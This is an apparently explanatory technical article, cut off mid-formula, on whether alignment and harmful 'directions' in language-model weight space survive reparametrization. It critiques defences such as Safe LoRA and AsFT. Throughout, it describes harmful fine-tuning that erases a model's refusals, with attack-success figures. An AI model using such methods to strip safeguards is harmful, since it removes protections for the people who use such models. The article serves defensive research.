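# Whether safety directions in weight space survive reparametrization and symmetry

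## What is a safety direction in weight space?

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine these probabilities. Developers first train a base model to predict ordinary text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Many users later fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on their own material.

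Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on harmless math problems was enough to break a model's guardrails. Because every stage of training changes the weights, many researchers describe training as movement through weight space and look for the directions in that space that matter for safety. However, angles and lengths in this space can change while the model's behaviour stays the same, because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, and any one setting can be written in different coordinates.

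### Checkpoints and their differences

A checkpoint is one saved setting of all of a model's weights. Listed in a fixed order, its n weights are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Meta's Llama-2-7B, which recurs in this literature, has about seven billion weights, so each of its checkpoints is a point in a space of about seven billion dimensions. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of all possible weight values weight space.

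Subtracting one point from another gives a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the term task vector for the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the model it started from:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

The subtraction goes weight by weight, so both models need the same architecture. Adding τ to the starting model gives back the fine-tuned one. Adding λτ moves the starting model part of the way there if λ is between 0 and 1, past the fine-tuned model if λ is greater than 1, and in the opposite direction if λ is negative.

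Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share fell to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same magnitude left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction, not just its size. All of their experiments combined models descended from the same pre-trained model.

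The alignment direction is the task vector of safety training. With θ₀ for the base model and θₐ for the aligned one,

a = θₐ − θ₀

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *AsFT*. *Safe LoRA* (2024) had already computed the same difference layer by layer, with Meta's Chat model as the aligned checkpoint. Because a includes the effects of everything the developer did between the two releases, including the training that taught the model to follow instructions, the name slightly overstates how specific a is to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, therefore also compute a second difference by fine-tuning the base model only on the safe responses in a public dataset. *CSULoRA* (2026) more cautiously calls the main components of a "practical proxies" for the directions relevant to alignment.

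The harmful direction is the change in weights that fine-tuning on harmful examples produces. If the training starts from the aligned model and ends at θₕ, then

h = θₕ − θₐ

Safety directions in weight space are directions in a model's weights, which stay fixed while the model runs. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) instead locates a "refusal direction" in the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each prompt, by taking the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

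### Angles, projections and singular values

Most claims about a and h are claims about the angle between them, and the angle comes from the inner product. For two vectors u and v,

⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

The sum is positive when the two changes mostly push the same weights the same way, and negative when they mostly push them in opposite ways. The length of a vector is ‖u‖ = √⟨u, u⟩. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle,

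cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction) and ignores how far each change went. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when the cosine is 0, so that a step along one makes no progress along the other.

A near-zero cosine between a and h means little without a comparison, because cosines near zero are normal in spaces this large. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is roughly 0.00001 for seven billion weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks in image models were also typically close to orthogonal, with larger cosines for related tasks such as two kinds of digit recognition.

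Projection splits a change into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder at right angles to it. The part of u along a is

(⟨u, a⟩ / ⟨a, a⟩) a

or, put simply, the shadow that u casts on the line through a. Take u = (3, 4) and a = (1, 1). The inner product is 7 and ⟨a, a⟩ is 2, so the shadow is (3.5, 3.5) and the remainder is (−0.5, 0.5). To project onto a subspace, a flat region with k independent directions, one collects k mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1 as the columns of a matrix Q and multiplies by P = QQᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Pu is the part of the change inside the subspace, and (I − P)u is the part outside, with I for the identity matrix.

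For a change to one layer there is a standard way to choose the subspace. A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does the change ΔW. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as

ΔW = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … in descending order, and with the u's orthogonal to each other and the v's likewise. Each term takes the part of the layer's input that lies along vᵢ and adds σᵢ times that amount to the output along uᵢ. The squared strengths add up to the squared length of ΔW, so the first few terms are the biggest pieces of the change. Ponkshe and colleagues take the first k vectors u₁, …, uₖ from the alignment update, form Pₖ = UₖUₖᵀ, and use it to keep or to delete the matching part of a later fine-tuning update. The cut at k is essential. The columns of a square matrix of full rank span the whole space, and projecting onto the whole space removes nothing.

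### What the directions are for

A developer who knew which directions in weight space refusals depend on might be able to compare a planned or finished fine-tuning run with them and estimate the damage before anyone finds a successful attack. Springer and colleagues want this kind of "predictive diagnostics" for models whose weights are public. Unrelated fine-tuning often harms safety, and they also explain why orthogonality seemed to make this unlikely. If the weights that matter for safety span k directions out of n, a random update of length 1 has a squared length of only about k/n inside them, which is tiny when n is in the billions. They argue that an update can start out orthogonal to the sensitive directions and then curve into them as training goes on.

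The other hope is to use a safety direction to block the damage from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the part of the update orthogonal to a, because measurements showed that harmful fine-tuning moved the weights in a direction nearly orthogonal to it. *Safe LoRA* acts after training and projects the finished update onto a subspace computed from the alignment difference. (LoRA makes fine-tuning less resource-intensive by adding a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix and training only those thin matrices.) *CSULoRA* keeps the part of the update that lies fully inside such a subspace and shrinks the rest instead of deleting it. These methods are appealing because the direction can be computed from two published checkpoints, without a new set of safety examples. Ponkshe and colleagues describe the best case, in which a simple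 projection would remove the unsafe part of an update and leave the useful part alone, but their own experiments are evidence against it.

Each of these methods relies on inner products or projections that count every weight equally in whatever coordinates the developer used to store the model.

### Moving the weights and renaming them

Two operations that people often confuse can disturb such calculations. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes them. A symmetry moves the weights to a different point in the same space without changing the function the network computes. A reparametrization describes the same point in different coordinates.

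Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the formal condition for a symmetry g:

f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every setting θ of the weights and every input x

The smallest possible two-layer network, f(x) = w₂w₁x, has one weight per layer. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change the output, so the settings (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3) and (4, 1.5) are different points in weight space that both compute 6x. So does every other pair whose product is 6. These pairs form the orbit of (2, 3), the set of all settings that symmetries can reach from it. Language models also have symmetries of this type, on a far larger scale.

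Reparametrizing a model can change the angle between two directions in weight space, even though the model itself stays the same. For example, if a model has two weights (θ₁, θ₂) and we record the second in a unit one third the size, the new coordinates are ψ = (θ₁, 3θ₂). In the old coordinates, the weight changes u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) are orthogonal because their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. In the new coordinates, they become (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their inner product is now 1 − 9 = −8 and their cosine is −0.8, so the angle between them is about 143 degrees.

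What went wrong is that the second calculation used the old rule for measuring angles on the new numbers. A metric is the rule that assigns lengths and angles to small changes of the weights. One can write it as a matrix G, with

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀGv

The ordinary inner product is the case G = I, the Euclidean metric, which sums the products of matching weights and counts each weight equally. Kristiadi and colleagues observe that researchers usually assume G = I without writing it down, then lose track of it when they change coordinates. Under a reparametrization with Jacobian J (the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old), a small change u becomes Ju, and the metric must become J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹ so that the J's cancel and the inner product keeps its value. In the example, the new metric multiplies the second coordinate's term by 1/9, so the inner product is 1 − 9/9 = 0 and the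 directions are perpendicular again.

This repair works for any metric, including the Euclidean one. It keeps an angle consistent once someone has chosen a metric, but it gives no reason to prefer G = I in the original coordinates to G = I in the new ones, or to the Fisher metric, which measures a change of the weights by its effect on the model's output probabilities. The rule also strictly applies only to small changes, whereas the vectors a and h are differences between whole checkpoints. If the new coordinates are a nonlinear function of the old ones, as in weight normalization, which writes a list of weights as a length times a unit vector, the difference between two checkpoints in the new coordinates is no longer J times the old difference.

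Symmetries are a separate problem, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. In the network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the weights (2, 3) and (4, 1.5) both give the function 6x. The coordinate system is the same at both points, and G = I applies at each. But adding 0.1 to the first weight changes the function to 6.3x at (2, 3) and to 6.15x at (4, 1.5), so steps of the same Euclidean length can change the function by different amounts, even when they start from equivalent models.

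Rewriting the weights in different coordinates can affect safety in practice, as Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* with a defence called WSR-Tune. The usual way of writing a 2×2 matrix is already a choice of coordinates, because it treats the matrix as a sum of four basis matrices with a single 1 in each. Kim, Won and colleagues ask whether another basis would suit fine-tuning better. They derive theirs from the inputs that each layer receives while the model processes harmful prompts paired with refusals. On a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, the average score over four kinds of attack (lower is safer) was 53.84 after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the 10% of weights most relevant to safety during fine-tuning lowered it to 33.95, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.43. In the new coordinates, freezing 10% lowered it to 14.67.

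The new basis in that experiment is a rotation of the old one, and rotations preserve every Euclidean inner product. The cosine between any two weight changes is therefore the same in both bases, but the tenth of the weights that matters most for safety is completely different. One has to check separately whether each claim depends on the basis.

A claim about the checkpoints θ₀, θₐ and θₕ, for instance that a and h are orthogonal, can be tested in two ways. The first test is whether the claim remains true when other checkpoints that compute exactly the same functions replace these three. The second is whether it remains true when the same checkpoints are written in other coordinates. A claim about behaviour, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, passes both tests because neither change affects the outputs. For a claim about an angle, the result of the first test depends on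 whether the same symmetry is applied to all three checkpoints or a separate one to each. The second test has no definite answer unless the claim specifies a metric.

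## What has been claimed about alignment directions and orthogonal harmful directions?

The idea that harmful fine-tuning moves a model at right angles to its safety training grew out of two papers from 2024. One group mapped how much random disturbance a model can withstand and still refuse, and another used the alignment direction to repair models after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues built on both in AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning), a defence that constrains the update during training. AsFT works well in their experiments, but it is much less clear that it works for the geometric reason they give.

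### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of safety-trained models along straight lines and measured refusals at each point. They plotted

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂)

where d̂ is the direction, α sets the distance, and S is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. Their prompts were 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, and they detected refusals by searching for keywords.

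They drew each random direction d from a Gaussian distribution and then rescaled it separately in every layer i:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖

With this rule, α = 0.1 changes every layer by a tenth of that layer's length. Without the rescaling, symmetries like the one in f(x) = w₂w₁x could make the landscape look flatter or sharper even though the function stays the same. So this line of work began by correcting raw Euclidean length, although the correction only handles the overall size of each layer.

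Peng and colleagues tested four models (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B). In all four, refusals hardly changed close to the original weights, then collapsed almost all at once farther away. They call the flat region the safety basin. Scores on knowledge and math questions instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually around them.

Fine-tuning easily moves a model out of the basin. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate from about 0.2% to 85.2% on the full set of 520 AdvBench prompts. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, the rate stayed close to zero. They plotted the path of the harmful run along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one, because the path is nearly orthogonal to almost any random direction and would not have been visible in a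 plot along random directions.

Tolerance to random noise is therefore weak evidence of tolerance to a direction that training has selected. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to quantify the difference. Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.003 on every weight, and the paper uses this result to derive a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning. The bound depends on the Euclidean distance between the fine-tuned and original weights.

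With seven billion weights, such a noise vector has a length of about 250. But for a score between 0 and 1, shifting the centre of the noise by a distance δ can, in the worst case, lower an average of 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight. At δ = 0.003, this is 0.61. The model tolerates random displacements about 80,000 times longer than the displacement at which a worst-case guarantee starts to fail.

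### Projecting the update

*Safe LoRA* works layer by layer. With V for one layer's part of the alignment direction, the method forms

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which is the textbook formula for projecting onto the space that V's columns span. It then compares the layer's LoRA update ΔW with the projected update ĈΔW. If their cosine is below a chosen threshold, ĈΔW replaces ΔW. The hypothesis is that updates which deviate from the alignment matrix are the root cause of the lost refusals.

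Computing the inverse takes about 2.2 seconds per layer on a modern graphics processor, so *Safe LoRA* also introduces a version that is about 250 times faster:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

Here ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.

Training on 100 purely harmful examples raised the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.058 to 4.66 on a five-point scale, with GPT-4 as the judge. Projecting every LoRA layer brought it back to 1.055. A more realistic test mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarize. Projecting seven layers, about 11% of the total, cut harmfulness from 2.63 to 1.297 and lowered the summary-quality score only slightly, from 50.66% to 49.79%. The original chat model scored 34% on summaries, so the projected model kept nearly all of its improvement on the task.

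### AsFT and the narrow safety basin

Yang and colleagues redrew the safety basin with the alignment direction a and the harmful direction h as its axes, and found that the models stayed safe much further along a than along h. Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed safe up to α = 0.1287 along a but only up to 0.0099 along h. For Qwen-2-7B-Instruct the limits were 0.6594 and 0.0149, and for Gemma-2-9B-It they were 0.3069 and 0.0046. The Llama plot had 100 steps between −0.5 and 0.5, so the limit along h is only about one step and its exact value means little, but the thirteenfold difference between the two limits is too large to depend on that precision.

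They call this shape a "narrow safety basin", a corridor that runs along a, with danger on either side. Because nobody knows in advance which harmful direction a user's data will produce, AsFT treats everything orthogonal to a as suspect. It splits each update into two parts,

ΔW = CΔW + C⊥ΔW, with C⊥ = I − C

where C is the same column-space projector as in *Safe LoRA*, and adds a penalty on the orthogonal part to the ordinary training loss:

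L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

A larger λ restrains the orthogonal part more strongly. Yang and colleagues set it to 1 by default.

Their main test trains Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news articles into four categories on 1,000 examples, up to a fifth of which are harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to unseen malicious instructions that a separate classifier judges unsafe.

| Harmful share of the training data | Plain fine-tuning | *Safe LoRA* | AsFT |
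|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 16.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 17.60 | 5.60 | 4.00 |
| 15% | 24.40 | 4.20 | 6.80 |
| 20% | 46.80 | 20.00 | 6.00 |
| Average harmful score | 21.52 | 6.76 | 4.08 |
| Average task accuracy (%) | 83.26 | 80.98 | 83.78 |

AsFT removes about four fifths of the harm that plain fine-tuning causes, without reducing accuracy. Its average harm is lower than *Safe LoRA*'s only because of the row with 20% harmful data. Over the other four rows, harm averages 3.45 for *Safe LoRA* and 3.60 for AsFT. AsFT is more accurate at the task in every row.

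The benefit extends beyond news articles and Llama-2. The average harmful score fell from 35.50 to 6.90 across four tasks and from 43.10 to 7.60 across four models. It also fell when Yang and colleagues repeated the news experiment with a second safety classifier (from 18.48 to 1.20) and with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA (from 21.95 to 4.99). When harmful examples made up 30% to 60% of the data, the average fell from 63.50 to 19.70, which is still high.

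The paper reports two different harmful scores for λ = 1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The score is 14.40 in the main results but 3.2 in a separate experiment that varies λ. Both are far below the 56 of plain fine-tuning, but the inconsistency affects the size of the benefit.

### Are harmful updates unusually orthogonal?

The geometric argument for AsFT is based on cosine measurements. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on between 10 and 500 harmful examples from each of four datasets and measured the cosine between each resulting h and a. The average was 0.00063, and they report 0.00849 for random directions. They conclude that harmful updates are much closer to orthogonal to a than expected by chance, and that a therefore encodes something significant about safety.

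But 0.00849 is far too large for random directions in a space of this size. Suppose a points along the first axis of an N-dimensional space. The cosine between a and a random vector of length 1 is then simply that vector's first coordinate. The squares of all N coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/N, and for large N a single coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√N. Its average absolute value is

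E|cos| ≈ √(2/(πN))

Peng and colleagues give the same formula. It holds for any vector a, whatever its structure, as long as the other vector is isotropic, meaning it has no preferred direction. The formula gives 0.00019 for one 4096 by 4096 matrix, where N is about 16.8 million, and about 0.00001 for all 6.7 billion weights.

The reported random cosine is thus too large by a factor of about 44 for a single matrix and about 870 for the whole model. Correcting the baseline reverses the comparison. A harmful cosine of 0.00063 is roughly three times the chance level for one matrix and 65 times that for the whole model, so harmful updates overlap with the alignment direction slightly more than isotropic noise would.

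The source of the 0.00849 figure is unclear. Yang and colleagues describe Gaussian draws for their plots of the basin, but they don't explain how they generated the random directions for the cosines. The README for their anonymised code, hosted under the GitHub account Ramyyang, lists scripts for fine-tuning and for measuring harm and accuracy, but none for this calculation.

The number is the average absolute cosine expected between random vectors in about 8,800 dimensions. No weight matrix in Llama-2-7B has so few entries, but single rows and columns have 4,096 or 11,008, so the code may have averaged cosines between short pieces of the matrices.

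The reported spread of the random cosines, about 0.3% of their value, also suggests that each is an average of many cosines between short vectors. For the harmful cosines, the spreads that Yang and colleagues report match the standard deviation across the four datasets. If they calculated the random spreads the same way, four separate draws of an absolute cosine should have differed by about 76% of their mean. Averaging tens of thousands of cosines between short vectors would remove most of that variation.

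The random entries may also not have been centred on zero. If they were drawn between 0 and 1, for instance, their positive average would make their cosine with the vector a depend mostly on the average entry of a, and it would barely change between draws. Both explanations are guesses. If the harmful cosines also came from averaging over short pieces, then 0.00063 isn't a whole-model cosine either, and we could only tell whether it is high or low by comparing it with a control from the same code.

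Isotropic noise is a weak control anyway, because real training updates are nothing like it. A better one would be harmless fine-tuning of the same length. In the AAAI version of their paper, Yang and colleagues describe training on benign data for exactly this purpose, but their table of cosines covers only harmful and random directions. Without the benign figures, the near-zero cosine can't distinguish harmful updates from any others. (Ponkshe and colleagues ran a comparison between harmful and useful updates for whole subspaces.)

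The cosines also describe a different kind of update from those in the main defence experiments. The harmful updates used to compute them have an average effective rank of 179, where effective rank is the sum of a matrix's singular values divided by the largest one. By default, Yang and colleagues test AsFT with LoRA updates of rank 8, whose effective rank can't exceed 8. The updates behind the cosines therefore presumably came from full fine-tuning.

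### What the projector computes

A cosine between a and h treats each as one long list of numbers. The projector C in AsFT's penalty instead treats the change in each layer as a matrix and depends on which outputs the matrix's columns can reach. An update can have zero cosine with a and still lie completely inside the space C projects onto.

In the smallest example, V is the 2×2 identity matrix and the update ΔW is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. Their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal. But V's columns span the whole plane, so C leaves ΔW unchanged and C⊥ΔW is zero. AsFT's penalty would therefore be zero for this update, even though the update is orthogonal to the alignment direction.

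The same thing happens for every square matrix V that has an inverse:

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I

This is an ordinary case. Both groups attach LoRA to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which are 4096 by 4096 in Llama-2-7B. If V is invertible there, the formula as printed makes *Safe LoRA* leave each update unchanged and makes AsFT's penalty zero whatever the model learns. Yang and colleagues measured an effective rank of about 700 for the alignment difference, but it could still be invertible, since a matrix can have a few hundred large singular values and thousands of small nonzero ones.

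The code evidently didn't apply the identity matrix, which would have left harmfulness unchanged. When *Safe LoRA* compares its two operators after purely harmful training, the version with the inverse gives a harmfulness of 1.18, against 4.66 without any projection. The difference might come from rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix, or from code that drops small singular values.

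A projector that treats V as one flattened vector would avoid the problem, because it would keep only the component of ΔW along V. This matches the cosines and the phrase "alignment direction", but neither paper uses that formula. In the AsFT preprint, Yang and colleagues say that for efficiency they replace the exact projector with the fast operator from *Safe LoRA*, VVᵀ/‖V‖_F.

The fast operator, VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, is not a projector. Applying a projector twice gives the same result as applying it once, and doubling V should not change the projector, because 2V spans the same space as V. But doubling V doubles the fast operator. If V is the 2×2 identity, the operator multiplies every update by 0.71, and if V is twice as large, it multiplies every update by 1.41. Its strength therefore depends on how far safety training moved the weights, and rescaling the weights can change it even when the model's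 outputs stay the same.

The factor is probably tiny for realistic matrices. If a 4096 by 4096 matrix V has an effective rank of 700, its largest squared singular value is at most about ‖V‖_F²/120, so VVᵀ/‖V‖_F multiplies each part of an update by at most about ‖V‖_F/120. If safety training changed each weight by about 0.001, ‖V‖_F would be about 4, and the operator would shrink every part of the update to less than 4% of its size. For even one direction to keep its full size, the typical change would have to be about 0.03 per weight, which is comparable to the weights themselves in models of this kind.

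### Another explanation for the same results

If the fast operator is close to zero, its complement C⊥ = I − C is close to the identity, and AsFT's penalty becomes

λ‖C⊥ΔW‖² ≈ λ‖ΔW‖²

In the example with changes of 0.001, the two sides differ by at most 7%. This is an ordinary penalty on the size of the update. It keeps the model near the safety-trained checkpoint, almost regardless of the direction in which the model moves.

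The flattened projector leads to the same conclusion. If an update's cosine with a is 0.00063, its component along a accounts for only about four ten-millionths (0.00063²) of its squared length, so removing that component has a negligible effect. The penalty depends less on a as harmful updates get closer to orthogonal to it.

A plain penalty on update size would produce the same pattern as the ablation in AsFT, which was meant to show that direction matters. Yang and colleagues found that the harmful score fell when they penalized the part of the update orthogonal to *a*, but not when they penalized the part along *a*. If C shrinks updates to 4% of their size or less, a penalty on ‖CΔW‖² is at least several hundred times weaker than one on ‖ΔW‖², so it would probably do very little. Raising λ from 0 to 100 on the news task cut the harmful score from 17.6 to 0.8 and accuracy from 84.3% to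 74.5%, as one would expect if the penalty were just keeping the weights from changing much.

Shrinkage could also account for much of what *Safe LoRA* achieves. After harmful training and projection of every layer, the model had a harmfulness score of 1.055, an attack success rate of 3.03% and a conversational quality score of 6.34, compared with 1.058, 3.03% and 6.31 for the untouched chat model. The projection seems to have mostly deleted the update. In the summarization experiment, the method projected only seven layers, and the others could have retained the new skill. The method does use the shape of V to choose those seven, so the alignment direction may still help by identifying the layers whose updates are worth undoing.

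One experiment in *Safe LoRA* is harder to reconcile with the geometric account. It replaced the base model as the unaligned checkpoint with a copy of the chat model fine-tuned on a few harmful samples. V is then the harmful direction with its sign reversed. Reversing the sign does not change the projector, so projecting onto V's columns should preserve whatever the new harmful update shares with the old one. Harmfulness was nevertheless low, and extremely close to the result with the base model.

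For models whose base checkpoint isn't available, Yang and colleagues instead use harmful data to estimate harmful directions, then steer training into the orthogonal complement. This variant lowered the average harmful score across different amounts of training data from 14.80 to 9.04, making it a weaker defence than standard AsFT, which reached 3.20. But it is better evidence that particular directions matter, because it targets directions that harmful training produced.

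None of the six baselines in the AsFT experiments is a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖². The closest is Lisa, which includes a term that limits how far the model drifts, but Lisa also trains on additional alignment data, so its average harmful score of 14.48 doesn't show whether the alignment direction contributes to AsFT's results. Two controls that need little compute would test this. One is the plain size penalty, tuned to the same task accuracy. The other replaces V with a random matrix that has the same singular values. If either matched AsFT, the alignment direction would not be contributing to its results.

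The narrow basin is a real finding, but orthogonality to *a* doesn't explain it. Random directions are also almost exactly orthogonal to *a*, and Peng and colleagues showed that models tolerate sizeable steps along them. The harmful direction is dangerous because training selected it for making harmful answers more likely, and nearly all other directions orthogonal to *a* lack that property. Moving along *a* isn't always safe either. A full step backwards along it turns the chat model into the base model, and an exact projector onto *a* would allow this step without penalty.

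*Safety Anchor*, a later paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, argues that large models are so redundant that attackers can easily find other pathways around restrictions on a model's internal changes. It proposes constraining the last step of the model's computation instead. AsFT also protects a model only when whoever runs the fine-tuning includes the penalty, so a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data can use it, but it won't stop someone who has downloaded the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

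## Do alignment updates span a subspace specific to safety?

Ponkshe and colleagues compared harmful and ordinary fine-tuning, a comparison missing from the AsFT measurements, on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They used whole subspaces instead of a single direction. They found that the directions alignment changed most are unusually effective both for learning math and for learning to give harmful answers, and concluded that safety is entangled with general learning.

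### Projections and controls

Ponkshe and colleagues build the projector Pₖ from the first k left singular vectors of either the alignment update or the update from training on safe responses alone. For an M by N weight matrix, a fraction ϱ between 0 and 1 sets the number of vectors:

k = ⌊ϱ · min(M, N)⌋

They then fine-tune the aligned model further, which produces a task update Δ, and build two edited models from it:

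W(parallel) = W(aligned) + PₖΔ

W(orthogonal) = W(aligned) + (I − Pₖ)Δ

Any k-dimensional subspace would capture some of the update, so the experiments include two controls. Random-K picks k singular vectors of the alignment update at random instead of the k strongest. Random uses the leading k singular vectors of a random matrix. To measure how much of an update a subspace captures, Ponkshe and colleagues define the energy-kept ratio

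Eₖ(Δ) = ‖PₖΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. An update that favours no direction spreads its squared length evenly over the M dimensions of the layer's output, so its ratio is about k/M.

### Equal length, unequal effect

Ponkshe and colleagues obtained the useful update by training on 20,000 math problems and the harmful one by training on 4,000 unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5.

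The energy-kept ratio rose linearly with k and was about the same for the alignment subspace and both controls. This held for both useful and harmful updates, so neither kind was concentrated in the top alignment directions.

The effects on behaviour did differ. Harmful training raised Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part of the update in the top quarter of the alignment directions gave a score of 2.34, while keeping only the part in either control subspace of the same rank gave 1.91. The alignment part raised the score about three and a half times as much as the control parts (0.60 against 0.17), although each had the same share of the update's squared length.

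The same pattern appears in all five models. The table gives the percentage of the full update's effect that remains at ϱ = 0.5, calculated from the paper's scores. The control columns list Random-K first and Random second.

| Model | Math gain, top alignment directions | Math gain, controls | Rise in harm, top alignment directions | Rise in harm, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 43%, 39% | 56% | 45%, 43% |
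| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43%, 43% | 69% | 43%, 35% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27%, 27% | 49% | 22%, 28% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50%, 50% | 52% | 21%, 25% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 0%, 14% | 44% | 28%, 22% |

Ponkshe and colleagues infer that the top directions are those in which changing the weights has large effects, good or bad. The table supports this, although their claim that the directions amplify both behaviours equally is a little too strong. On average, the top directions beat the controls by about 23 percentage points for harm and 13 for math. The difference between these two margins may be noise, because the tables give accuracy to two decimals without error bars, and Qwen-2.5 7B gained only 0.07 in total, so a change of 0.01 shifts its result by 14 points.

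The part of an update inside the alignment subspace did more harm here than a random part of the same size. This is evidence against the idea behind AsFT and *Safe LoRA*, which treat that part as the safe one.

Euclidean length is a poor measure of behavioural effect, because a model can be much more sensitive to some weight changes than to others of the same length. The Fisher metric is meant to measure this sensitivity. Much of an update's length may also be close to noise, because AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, scales its steps so that most weights move by similar amounts, whether or not the movement helps with the task. Rounding may add more noise. The models used a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02, a typical weight size, are about 0.0001 apart. That is around ten times a typical AdamW step at the learning rate of 0.00001, so many steps would have been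 rounded to zero or rounded up unless the optimizer kept a more precise copy of the weights.

The fraction ϱ can overstate how much of an update the projection keeps. At ϱ = 0.99, where the update should be nearly intact, the Random control on Qwen-2.5 3B gave a harmfulness of 1.83, compared with 2.16 for the full update. The shapes of the matrices probably explain part of the gap. Llama-2-7B has feed-forward matrices of 11,008 by 4,096, which have at most 4,096 left singular vectors in an output space of 11,008 dimensions. Even at ϱ = 0.99, the projection therefore keeps only about 37% of a typical update to such a matrix. The controls lose just as much, so the comparison between subspaces is still fair.

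### Removing the subspace from a mixed update

A company that fine-tunes models for customers is more likely to face a dataset with some harmful examples hidden in it. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. They report that this reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as deleting random subspaces, but reduced math accuracy faster.

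The published numbers for this experiment are hard to interpret, so the first experiment is the stronger evidence. The table captions describe the parallel projection, which keeps the subspace, and the scores rise towards those of the fine-tuned model as ϱ grows, as they would if more of the update were kept. Some of the scores also look like copying errors. For Llama-2-7B, the harmfulness scores of both controls at ϱ = 0.01, 0.25 and 0.50 match those from the purely harmful experiment to two decimal places, even though the training data were different.

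Several follow-up checks support this result. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, projecting single layers separated safety from learning no better than projecting all layers. General knowledge scores stayed stable in the two models tested, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 6% or below, so the changes in harmfulness don't come from a broken or overcautious model. The same pattern appeared in a Llama-3.2 1B model whose safety training used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

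The second candidate subspace comes from training on safe responses alone. That training lowered the harmfulness score of base Llama-2-7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own alignment lowered it to 1.74. Testing this subspace is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because better safety training might produce a safety subspace even if this training did not.

### Which updates share directions?

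A safety subspace might still exist somewhere outside the top alignment directions. If so, one would expect alignment training and harmful training to meet there, since they push safety in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues look for this with a measure they call mode subspace overlap. For each of two updates, they take the fewest left singular vectors that account for a chosen share η of its squared length. With these vectors as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, numbering k₁ and k₂, the overlap is

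MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

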